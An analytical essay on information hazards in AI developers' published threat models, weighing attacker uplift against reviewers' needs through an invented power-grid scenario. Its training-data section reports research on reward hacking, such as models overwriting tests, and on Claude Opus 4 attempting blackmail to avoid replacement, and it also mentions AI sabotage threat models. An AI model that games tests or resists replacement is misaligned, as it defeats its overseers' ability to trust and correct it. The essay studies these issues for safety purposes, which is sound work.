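# Information hazards in publishing AI threat models, and tiered disclosure as a remedy

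## What an AI threat model contains and why publishing it can be risky

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as helping a novice build a weapon or break into a computer network. To decide what to test, a company first writes a threat model, which describes an actor, a harm, the steps that lead to the harm, and the points at which an AI system would help. Companies publish parts of their threat models so that outsiders can judge whether the tests are any good, but attackers can read them too. One answer is tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences more or less detailed versions of the same document. The developer still has to make hard judgements about how much a given detail would help an attacker, how much leaving it out would hinder outside reviewers, and who should see the withheld details.

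### What threat models are for

A threat model determines which capabilities a developer tests, what result counts as dangerous, and which safeguards follow. Under its safety policy, Google DeepMind first traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its threshold at the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release for a model that reaches its "High" threshold in a category such as biology, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, compares both policies with those of ten other developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and METR treats threat models as necessary context for choosing them.

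The tests seldom cover a whole path to harm, as Meta acknowledges in a passage of its framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The path to a catastrophe usually runs through many things outside the AI model, so Meta describes an essential part of the path and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" that part. This is sensible, but it works only if Meta has picked the right part. If the real obstacle lies elsewhere, the test result is weak evidence about the danger.

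The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the choice of test. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts such work now requires. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. (Uplift is how much a given piece of help raises an actor's chance of causing harm.) The same finding might well have met the old threshold. Whether the change was reasonable depends on the threat model, specifically on which routes to a weapon one thinks likely. The blogger thezvi,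 in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the shortage of experts as a fair main scenario but worries about watching only that route.

Some threat models have no human attacker. In one of Anthropic's, an AI model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions. Outsiders have good reason to check these threat models too, but the risk of publishing is easiest to see when a person could read the document and act on it.

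### How much detail developers publish

Safety frameworks, such as the policies above, set thresholds and commit developers to safeguards in advance. A system card is released with a particular model and reports its test results. Its conclusions can be very short. For example, Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 sums up the model's uplift to would-be makers of chemical and biological weapons as limited, with some uncertainty. A risk report combines threat models, test results and safeguards into an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months, and each is to include its threat models and the criteria it used to choose them.

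The first of these, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February, is fairly typical in its level of detail. It covers four threat models and, for each, describes the threat, AI's role in it, how large the harm could be, how likely it is, and why Anthropic treats the threat as a priority. The August report runs to 186 pages and is also divided by threat model.

One of the four threat models covers known types of chemical and biological weapon. The actors are individuals or small groups with limited resources. Anthropic describes the likelihood in qualitative terms, saying that AI could materially raise the chance of an attack but that methods for assessing this remain very uncertain. It lists the attackers' obstacles as bottlenecks in knowledge, skill and automation. It is more specific about time, assuming that a non-expert would need steady help over weeks or months, with dozens of queries.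 This assumption shapes the safeguards because it leads Anthropic to worry most about jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that keep working from one question to the next. Anthropic says it would be less confident in its protections if a single short session turned out to be enough.

The test results come with more numbers. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63%, an uplift of 2.53 times. Those with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, or 1.70 times. Both models fell short of Anthropic's danger threshold of 2.8 times, and every participant in the Opus 4 group still hit critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless put Opus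 4 under its stricter protections, because it was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for them, and left Sonnet 4 under the lighter ones. Attentive readers can also see that these figures are old, because Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the report.

Other tests get a name, a line of description, a score and sometimes a threshold. For example, one model scored 0.89 against a threshold of 0.8 on a task labelled only "Virology Task 1", but the table gives little detail about what the task required. Anthropic has also replaced an entire section on its safeguards with a note that it removed the content for reasons of public safety, and it has cut an appendix.

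### Information hazards

The worry behind such cuts is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Here it means a risk that arises because true information spreads and someone uses it to cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines the term more broadly to include harm that information does without an attacker, and its catalogue even includes spoilers and disappointment. Three of its types are relevant to threat models.

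A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Someone with the right training who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and sometimes showing that a thing is possible is enough help. An attention hazard comes from pointing attackers to an option, even if every fact about it was already public. For example, if a government's public discussion of defence dwells on viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses are more promising than conventional explosives.

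Attention hazards may be the most awkward of the three for threat models, though they are easy to dismiss. Bostrom explains that there are countless ways to do harm, an adversary cannot explore them all, and anything that narrows the search saves him work. A threat model is partly the written result of that same search, carried out by experts who noted which options look worst. Bostrom observes of defence planning in general that the better defenders concentrate on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. The argument that the information is already on the internet is therefore an incomplete defence of publishing.

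Secrecy can also do harm, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. Bostrom leaves open how common or serious information hazards are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. A developer can use his types to notice a hazard but still has to work out how large it is.

### An invented example: the power operator

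An invented case can illustrate each field of a threat model without describing a real route to harm. Suppose a small group wants to shut down a fictional power operator and turns to an AI model for help. A developer worried about this might write the following threat model. The probabilities assume the group has no AI help.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | A small group with general computer skills, little money and nobody inside the company |
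| Aim | Shut down the operator |
| Steps | 1. Prepare. 2. Get in. 3. Understand the system. 4. Cause the shutdown. 5. Delay the repair. |
| Hardest step | Step 3, understand the system |
| AI capability that would ease it | Explaining an unfamiliar technical system to people who have never worked with one |
| Probability estimates | Two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of success; chances for the five steps of 50%, 50%, 10%, 50% and 80% |
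| Damage | $1 billion per success |
| Matching test task | Volunteers with the group's skills try to understand a mock system, some with the AI model and some with only the internet |

These entries are deliberately short. In a fully specified threat model, with every step, bottleneck, estimate and test task filled in, step 3 alone might take up several pages, and the test task would come with its materials and a marking scheme.

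The 1% is the product of the five step chances, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have gone well:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.01

Two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage, give an expected damage of $20 million a year. If an AI model doubles the chance of success at step 3, from 10% to 20%, the chance for the whole attempt doubles to 2% and the expected damage rises to $40 million. If the model instead made step 5 certain to succeed, the whole attempt would succeed 1.25% of the time and the expected damage would be $25 million. Both figures assume there are still two attempts a year, which probably understates the damage, since an easier attack may tempt more people. Step 3 has more room for improvement, so the developer builds its test around that step. It might count a model as dangerous if volunteers who use it succeed twice as often as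 those who do not.

A checker from outside the company will want to know whether this test can be trusted. She will ask whether step 3 is really the hardest, because if the group would get stuck at step 2 instead, the developer has measured the wrong thing and a good result should not reassure anyone. She will also ask whether the mock system is enough like a real one, and where the 10% came from. To answer these questions, she needs the detailed description of the steps, the reasoning behind the estimates and the test task itself.

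An attacker could use much of the same material. The group can learn from the label on step 3 where to spend its money or whom to recruit, and from the description of the AI capability what to ask a model for. It can put that request to a rival developer's model with weaker safeguards, rather than to the model of the developer that wrote the document. The test task is close to a practice exercise, and the marking scheme shows what a good answer looks like. In Bostrom's terms, the task materials could be a data hazard and the route through the five steps an idea hazard. Singling out step 3 could be an attention hazard even if every fact about it is already public.

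The fields that let a checker judge the test are often the ones that would help an attacker, and tiered disclosure tries to ease this conflict. The overlap is only partial, since nobody could learn to attack a power company from the $1 billion figure or from the statement that the attackers are few and poor. A group that already includes someone who knows such systems also gains little from reading that step 3 is hard.

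Publishing Deloitte's rubric from the real trial described above would help outside experts judge much better what a score of 63% means, but it would presumably also show a would-be attacker how a good plan differs from a bad one. Outsiders can check some things from public evidence. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examines Anthropic's conclusion about novel chemical and biological weapons from outside. It establishes that the conclusion rests mostly on red-teaming, in which people try to draw harmful help out of a model, and on the model's failure there to show strategic judgement or expert-level ideas. But a checker would need to know what the red-teamers asked to decide whether they asked the right things.

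Developers have three remedies, which they can combine. They can redact passages before a document goes to a wider audience, as Anthropic did in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), partly to avoid telling threat actors too much about its current protections. They can also publish a summary that states the sensitive parts in general terms. For example, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that AI agents may ease "operational bottlenecks" for threat actors but gives no more detail than phrases like coordinating tasks and managing tool use. Finally, they can give the full version to a few people who are able to check it. Anthropic let METR read five passages missing from the public text, and METR lists them among its evidence in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

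## Judging how much a published detail would help an attacker

A developer deciding whether to redact a detail has to estimate how much extra harm publishing it would cause. Harm that attackers could do without the detail doesn't count against publishing it.

The invented power operator shows how to put a figure on this. The group makes two attempts a year, each with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage. Suppose the draft threat model includes a paragraph, under step 3, on what newcomers usually get wrong about systems like the operator's. If reading it would raise the chance of success from 1.0% to 1.1%, publishing it adds $2 million a year in expected damage:

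2 × (0.011 − 0.010) × $1 billion = $2 million

But if most of the paragraph is already in textbooks, the group could have learned that part anyway, so publication would raise the chance only to 1.01% and add $0.2 million a year.

Nobody can estimate the chance of a successful attack to a hundredth of a percentage point, so these figures are only useful for rough comparisons and for seeing which guesses matter most. Here the answer changes tenfold depending on how much is already public, which the developer can check. The developer can then weigh the added damage against what outsiders would lose if it cut the paragraph.

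### Questions to ask of each detail

Biologists have faced a similar problem with research results that could help someone make a weapon. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) suggests several tests for spotting hazardous results, and most of them also apply to threat models.

How much a detail would help an attacker depends partly on whether the attacker could use it. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if the person who has it is a terrorist without the money, equipment or skill to act on it. It also depends on whether the detail is available elsewhere. Lewis and colleagues would call information high-risk only if it gives a significant capacity for harm beyond what is already widely available.

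A detail can be useful and new and still change little, because the attacker would get stuck somewhere else. Lewis and colleagues compare the things an attacker needs to the pieces of a puzzle. A piece is worth less when more of the others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous. That piece may be practical know-how rather than a fact. Information also helps more when it replaces something the attackers are short of. The group attacking the power operator lacks an insider, so a page containing what an insider would know would help it more than a page about computers.

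The developer should also ask whether the detail singles out one option among many. This is the attention hazard again, and it mostly affects how many attempts people make. For example, the developer might describe this operator in the threat model as the easiest target in its industry. If that line prompts one more attempt each year, it adds $10 million in expected damage, five times as much as the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes adds, even though the line has no technical content.

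The expected damage from publishing a detail also depends on how severe a successful attack would be. If an attack did $100 billion of damage, the paragraph on newcomers' mistakes would add $200 million a year in expected damage. Lewis and colleagues consider severity in two real cases. In one, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they took to be a new type of botulinum toxin. The worst outcome looked more like a new terror weapon than a global catastrophe, so Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure. In the other, an experiment on mousepox raised the fear that someone could make smallpox resistant to vaccines. They think publication needs stronger arguments in its favour when the worst outcome threatens civilisation.

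Finally, the developer usually can't undo a publication that turns out to be a mistake, because other people will have copied the document, and a public row over a late attempt to suppress it may draw attackers' attention to it. The $2 million is also an annual figure, so over ten years the paragraph would add $20 million, or more if the attack gets easier in the meantime. Lewis and colleagues advise judging a hazard by what it is likely to become, for example when a technique is about to get much cheaper. The hazard could also shrink. If the operator replaces the system that the paragraph describes, the paragraph will be of little use to anyone.

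The answers will often be uncertain, which Lewis and colleagues treat as a reason for caution. The arithmetic supports them. If a detail has a 90% chance of adding $0.2 million a year and a 10% chance of adding $20 million, its expected cost is about $2.2 million a year, nearly all of it from the unlikely case. But secrecy can prolong the uncertainty. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the organism that made the supposedly new toxin, their results contradicted the claim that existing antitoxins did not work against it. Secrecy had probably made it harder to find out that the hazard was smaller than it had seemed.

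### Usefulness and availability in practice

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials had to decide quickly which maps, images and other location data to remove from public view. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), the research organisation RAND examined how much of this federal data would have helped an attacker. One group of analysts imagined a range of attacks and worked out what information each would need. Another searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. The analysts then asked whether each dataset would help an attacker and whether the same information was available elsewhere.

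| Judgement | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to find elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| So important that an attack would be impossible without it | 0 | 0% |

The largest drop came when people who understood attacks joined the review. RAND's specialists in location data made the first estimate alone, without considering what attackers need, and judged more than three-quarters of the sample potentially dangerous. Most of that danger disappeared when they reviewed the datasets with RAND's targeting experts. For example, a map showing the location of a nuclear power plant may look sensitive, but the plant is listed in the phone book. A developer could easily make the same mistake if it asks only biologists or engineers to read a draft threat model. It also needs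 a reader who knows how attackers plan.

RAND's search for alternatives covered more than 300 sources outside the federal government, including company websites, universities and hobbyists' web pages. The Toxics Release Inventory, a federal list of chemical releases from industrial sites, shows how the two tests work together. The analysts thought it might add a little to an attacker's general knowledge, but the same or better information was easy to find elsewhere, so they rated its overall significance very low. Some of the alternative sources had originally copied their data from the government. A developer that finds a detail elsewhere may therefore be seeing a copy of something it published earlier, and deleting the original would not remove the copies.

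The 0.6% figure does not apply to threat models, because government agencies made these maps for ordinary purposes such as public safety and economic development, whereas people write threat models to find weaknesses. RAND made an exception for information that reveals vulnerabilities that are not obvious or widely known, such as a choke point in a power grid. It also found that attackers can easily get the information they need to choose and locate a target, but have much more trouble finding what they need to plan the attack, such as a site's internal layout and current security practices. A fully specified threat model would contain a good deal of this planning information.

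The study's ratings are rough estimates by analysts, who could not observe what real attackers would do with the data. RAND also did not examine what an attacker could learn by combining datasets that are harmless on their own.

### Evidence that warnings guide attackers

Another weakness of RAND's test of availability is that it would clear a warning made up entirely of public facts, even if the warning gave someone the idea of an attack. A 1999 message about biological and chemical weapons suggests that warnings can do this. Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, sent it on 15 April to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee. After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan, a journalist found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul.

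Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about biological weapons. He wrote that, despite their extreme danger, "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our ..." by repeatedly expressing concern that people could make them simply, with easily available materials. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* quotes the message and suggests that the idea may have come from a television appearance in November 1997, when the US defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a bag of sugar to show how little anthrax could kill half the population of Washington.

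George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, instead dates al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin, a nerve agent. Both accounts could be true, since the attack may have started the interest and American warnings may have steered it towards biological weapons. Still, al-Zawahiri's explanation deserves some weight because he wrote it privately to a colleague.

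Al-Qaeda's work on the idea was less impressive. Its programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Al-Zawahiri thought that hiring a specialist would be faster, safer and cheaper than learning from books, but the first one, a Pakistani microbiologist, could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about the lack of money. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, who had only a bachelor's degree, continued the work in Kandahar until October 2001, when the invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon the laboratory. A US commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had got further than intelligence agencies had first estimated, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes work on several agents. But the Combating Terrorism Center describes repeated difficulty in finding the right people and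 materials, and no finished weapon.

In the calculation above, the warnings seem to have raised the number of attempts, while the chance of success stayed low. The added risk can still be serious when a success would be catastrophic. Lewis and colleagues give an older case, in which the public renunciation of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols convinced Japan that Western powers thought them useful. It is very hard to say how often this happens, because historians can only find the cases where a warning drew an attacker's interest. Attackers who ignore a warning have no reason to record it.

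The message is a clue to which warnings to worry about. Al-Zawahiri listed what attracted him to the weapons: they were as destructive as nuclear ones, they were hard to defend against, and the enemy thought them easy to make. A developer could convey all of this without giving any technical detail. But al-Qaeda found the weapons far from easy to make. A threat model that accurately describes how hard an attack would be may therefore attract fewer people than a vague warning that anyone could do it.

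### Whether information is the bottleneck

Al-Qaeda's trouble with people and materials fits a common objection to redaction, that attackers seldom fail for lack of information. A biology laboratory experiment gives the objection some support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading AI models of the time, without the safety classifiers that normally screen the models' answers.

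Only four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) finished the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The difference is well within chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory technique is easier to learn by watching someone.

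One of the models available was Claude Opus 4, which had more than doubled people's scores in Anthropic's planning trial. The participants and tasks were different, so the comparison is tentative, but it suggests that a much better plan may not get a beginner much further in the laboratory. The internet-only group already had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and nearly everything on the web, and a published threat model would have given them one more document to read.

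People with AI help succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also got further through the individual steps of most tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI help makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help could slightly lower the chance of success or more than double it. Because so few people finished the sequence, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

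The trial cannot rule out large uplift from later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models are better and people are learning to use them. It also provides no evidence about skilled groups, since it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An expert may be able to spot a wrong answer and ask a better question, and might lack only one piece of information. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, which is where al-Qaeda's first recruit got stuck.

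Results differ for work done entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on such tasks from about 5% to more than 17%. Both results make sense if information helps most with reading, reasoning and writing, and least with work that needs manual skill. This is bad for the power operator, because the group can't avoid the desk work of understanding the system. The evidence that beginners struggle in a laboratory therefore doesn't show that publishing the details of step 3 is safe.

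The same evidence suggests that general facts in a biological threat model are less worrying than details that would replace practical experience, such as advice on recognising and correcting common mistakes. Merely stating that an attack needs skilled people is unlikely to help anyone acquire the skill.

### Whether AI makes withholding pointless

A capable AI model can write threat scenarios on request, which seems to weaken the case for withholding them. If an attacker can ask a model for twenty ways to shut down a power operator, the developer gains little by hiding that they exist.

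Lewis and colleagues consider the similar problem of hazards that attackers could rediscover themselves. They think it is fine to share easily discovered hazards widely if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, since those attackers probably know about them already. But if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy idea can be risky, because many of them would never have thought of it. AI models presumably help unskilled attackers think of more ideas, so the argument for withholding an idea merely because amateurs might miss it is getting weaker.

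But the group still has to choose among the twenty routes. A published threat model shows which one the developer's experts chose after studying the problem and perhaps running expensive tests. Suppose only one route would work and the group can prepare for only one. A blind pick from the list has a 5% chance of being right, but if the group follows the developer's choice, it has the same chance of being right as the developer, even though every route was already on the list.

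The example exaggerates the difference, because an AI model would also rank its suggestions. But the ranking may be poor, and a beginner may not know enough to tell. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models often gave participants the wrong genetic sequences and reagents for one of the tasks. Expert endorsement is therefore valuable even to someone who already has a model's suggestions, just as a doctor's opinion is valuable to someone who has already looked up their symptoms. The endorsement will add less as AI rankings get closer to those of experts, but it is unclear how soon that will happen.

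Test results can be a particularly strong endorsement. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* warns that demonstrating a threat in practice may create a greater information hazard than proposing it in theory, and advises taking as few steps as possible towards a real hazard when raising a concern. A developer that reports a successful test of step 3 has moved from supposing that AI could help there to showing that it did, at least on a mock system.

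The developer can partly test whether withholding a detail is worthwhile by repeatedly asking several publicly available models the sort of question the attacker would know how to ask, then recording how often the detail appears and how highly the models rank it. If it is regularly at the top of the list, redacting it achieves little. If it appears occasionally among many wrong answers, publishing it would save the attacker the work of picking it out. The developer would have to repeat the test as models improve, and it can't make a detail hard to find again after publishing it.

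AI can also make publication more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues mention technical jargon as a mild protection, since professionals can follow it more easily than outsiders. An AI model can explain the jargon. It can also search many documents and combine what it finds, which is the problem RAND left aside. A developer that checks its threat model only one paragraph at a time may therefore approve paragraphs that are individually harmless but harmful together. The developer should also ask a model what someone could infer from the whole document.

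### Threat models as training data

Developers train AI models on text from the internet, which may include published threat models. An AI model trained on descriptions of AI systems misbehaving might become more likely to misbehave in the same way. This risk is separate from helping a human attacker, and it applies mainly to threat models in which the AI system itself does the harm.

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is a form of cheating in which a model gets a high score by defeating the purpose of its task, for example by overwriting the test that checks its code instead of fixing the code. The researchers used an AI model to generate documents that described Claude, Anthropic's own model, as prone to reward hacking but did not demonstrate it. After training on these documents,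 the largest model they tested cheated in 9.1% of its responses, up from 4.7%. Training it instead on documents in which Claude never cheats reduced the rate to 3.5%.

This showed that descriptions alone can change behaviour, though the effect did not appear in every model. Hu and colleagues then added the kind of training that developers normally use to make a model helpful and harmless, which removed the increase in overwritten tests and nearly all of the increase in deception. Some milder effects survived.

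The amount of text matters too. In work they describe as preliminary, Hu and colleagues used about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), and most of the change came within the first 59 million. A 186-page risk report might contain roughly 120,000 tokens, so it would take about 500 such reports to reach even the smaller figure. Copies, news stories and online discussion would add to the total, but one developer's threat model is still a very small part of a model's training data.

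Later work gives more reason to think that the general body of writing about AI affects how models behave. For *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text, then asked them to choose between a well-behaved and a badly behaved action in many invented situations. The model trained on ordinary internet text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced the rate to 31%. Adding documents about badly behaved AI, at about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, while adding a similar amount about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%.

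The finding about bad examples is weaker than it looks. Adding them made no difference on a separate set of questions for which Tice and colleagues had not generated matching documents. After further training, the model given the bad examples behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. But they also found other ways of adding such documents that caused lasting harm, so further training is not a complete defence. The benefit of good examples was larger and more consistent than the effect of bad ones.

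Anthropic has since offered a similar explanation for why its model Claude Opus 4, in tests involving a fictional company, often tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being replaced. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that Anthropic blames internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company as saying that its models have not resorted to blackmail in testing since Claude Haiku 4.5, and that stories about AIs behaving admirably helped. This is Anthropic's own diagnosis, and science fiction probably accounts for much more of that text than threat models do.

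All this makes training data a fairly weak reason to redact an ordinary threat model. The reason might be stronger for an entirely new form of misbehaviour, because no other text would describe it, but these experiments used behaviours that people had already discussed at length. A developer can also keep a document out of its own training data while leaving it online, though it can't make other developers do the same.

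## Judging what outsiders lose when detail is withheld

Redacting a passage may also remove information a reader needed to notice a mistake. To estimate that loss, a developer has to know what a competent checker would look for.

### What a checker needs to see

Someone checking the threat model for the power operator has four main questions, and each depends on different fields.

| Question | Fields she needs | What else she needs |
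|---|---|---|
| Did the developer consider the right actors? | Actor, aim | The other actors it considered, and why it left them out |
| Did it find the hardest step? | Steps, hardest step, probability estimates | The reasoning behind each estimate |
| Does the test measure that step? | Hardest step, AI capability, test task | The marking scheme, the volunteers' background, and whether the AI model's safeguards were on |
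| Does the danger threshold follow? | Probability estimates, damage, test task | How much added risk the developer will accept, and when it set the threshold |

The developer can publicly explain its choice of actors at little risk. The checker might ask why the threat model covers outsiders but not a resentful employee, who would already understand the system. A list of the actors the developer rejected, with a sentence on each, would give the checker enough information to challenge that choice.

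She needs the chances for the individual steps to judge whether step 3 is the hardest. Suppose she knows the industry and thinks the group's chance of getting in at step 2 is about 5% rather than 50%. The whole attempt would then succeed 0.1% of the time, and the expected damage would be $2 million a year instead of $20 million. An AI model that raised the chance at step 2 to 50% would multiply the expected damage by ten, and a test of step 3 would miss this increase. A reader who saw only the overall figure of 1% could not raise this objection.

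The test itself is harder to discuss in public. The checker may want to know whether the mock system came with a manual that the real one lacks, or whether the marking scheme credited answers that would fail in practice. She also needs to know whether the AI model's safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to help can look as harmless as one that can't.

The developer counts a model as dangerous if it doubles the chance of success at step 3, which would add $20 million a year in expected damage. A model that raised the chance by 90% would pass, although it would add $18 million a year. The checker will want to know why the developer accepts $18 million but not $20 million, and the answer would not help an attacker.

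### The STREAM reporting standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns many of these needs into a checklist of 28 criteria, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist covers chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion.

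Three of the criteria connect a test to a threat model. The developer must name the type of actor, the means of attack and the AI capability that would help, and for full marks must explain why the test measures that capability well. The developer must also state which scores would show that the capability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In an invented example, a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems, because the test is easier than the real work. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the skill.

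The developer must also publish at least one sample question with an answer, but it may redact most of both. In their sample, McCaslin and colleagues redact the organism, the change made to it and every step of the procedure. They keep the structure of the question, the rough length of the missing passages and a note that the question is of about average difficulty. These few details are enough for a reader to judge how demanding the test is without learning how to carry out the procedure.

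Another criterion is what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer gave these conditions to a credible outsider in advance. Sharing them in advance makes it harder for the developer to move the threshold after a worrying result.

Developers can leave out sensitive information without losing marks if they give it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement about it. Readers then have more than the developer's word, though how much they can rely on the statement depends on what the independent party examined and was free to say.

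STREAM measures the quality of reporting, so a developer can get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. This is reasonable, since readers could then see that the test is bad. A bigger gap here is that the criteria on threat models don't require a list of steps or any probabilities. A checker might therefore be unable to tell whether the developer had tested the hardest step, even if the developer met all of these criteria.

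### The case for openness

Perhaps the best reason to publish is that the developer doesn't know who will find its mistakes. It will choose reviewers whose expertise looks relevant, but the person who notices the problem with step 2 may be a retired engineer whom nobody thought to ask. Vetted reviewers do find faults, as METR has, but they will miss any that none of them knows how to recognise. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares three developers' reports with STREAM, notes that several developers already share many details with chosen outside organisations, and argues that more detailed public reporting would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements.

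Publication also gives defenders time to prepare. McCaslin and colleagues argue that test results can help others forecast dangerous capabilities and work on safeguards or defensive technology before those capabilities arrive. This preparation matters most when a developer plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), because the developer usually can't take them back. In the invented case, the power operator could use that time to retrain its staff or change the system that step 3 depends on.

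Publishing threat models also lets readers compare developers. Two companies may both report that their models give "limited uplift" when one tested complete beginners and the other tested graduate students. Readers who had both threat models could see the difference. They could also see whether the companies disagreed about the hardest step, which would suggest that at least one of them was testing the wrong thing.

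Finally, secrecy can hide weak or dishonest work. McCaslin and colleagues recall that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests and that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. An AI developer has a better excuse for secrecy than either company had. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats security and competition as separate motives for withholding information, and the reader of a redacted report can't easily tell which one led to the redactions. A developer that expects strangers to read its threat model also has a reason to be careful with it, even if nobody finds an error.

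These arguments are strong, but they assume that capable people will read the document. A long threat model may attract many readers but very few who check its estimates.

### When disclosure helps defenders more than attackers

"There is no security through obscurity" is a slogan in computer security, while "loose lips sink ships" is a wartime one. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Swire (2004) explains how each can be right in its own setting. He distinguishes four cases by how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

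| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The open-source case assumes that disclosure gives attackers little or no help, that it leads to better defences, and that it spreads those defences to other people who need them. The probabilities for each step in the invented threat model might meet the first two assumptions. The task materials for step 3 would probably help attackers too much to meet the first, but they may still lead to better defences. That puts them in the information-sharing category, which is the kind of material tiered disclosure is designed for.

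Swire attributes much of the difference between software and military defence to repeated attacks. A hidden trap works well against the first soldiers to approach a base. Hackers can easily attack a firewall or a popular program many times and learn from each attempt, so they soon discover its secrets. The group attacking the power operator makes only two attempts a year and may be arrested after the first, so a secret about step 3 could last much longer. An AI model's safeguards are closer to software, since users can keep trying different questions until the developer notices and stops them.

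Software also has the advantage that its makers can repair it. Once a company learns of a flaw and releases a patch, the published flaw is useful only against people who have not installed the patch. A vaccine or treatment, by contrast, may take years to develop, and some biological pathways may never have a good defence. The power operator is somewhere in between, because it could replace its system but perhaps not quickly.

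Even in software, full disclosure can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of their potential targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after a flaw was reported. Experience with software is therefore not enough to justify confidence in publishing a biological threat model.

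When Swire circulated his draft on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004) objected to its comparison between software and physical security, arguing that people know if someone has stolen their chair but may not know if someone has hacked them. The same problem affects threat models. A developer will rarely find out that an attacker has used one, so it can't publish a little, watch for harm and then decide whether to publish more.

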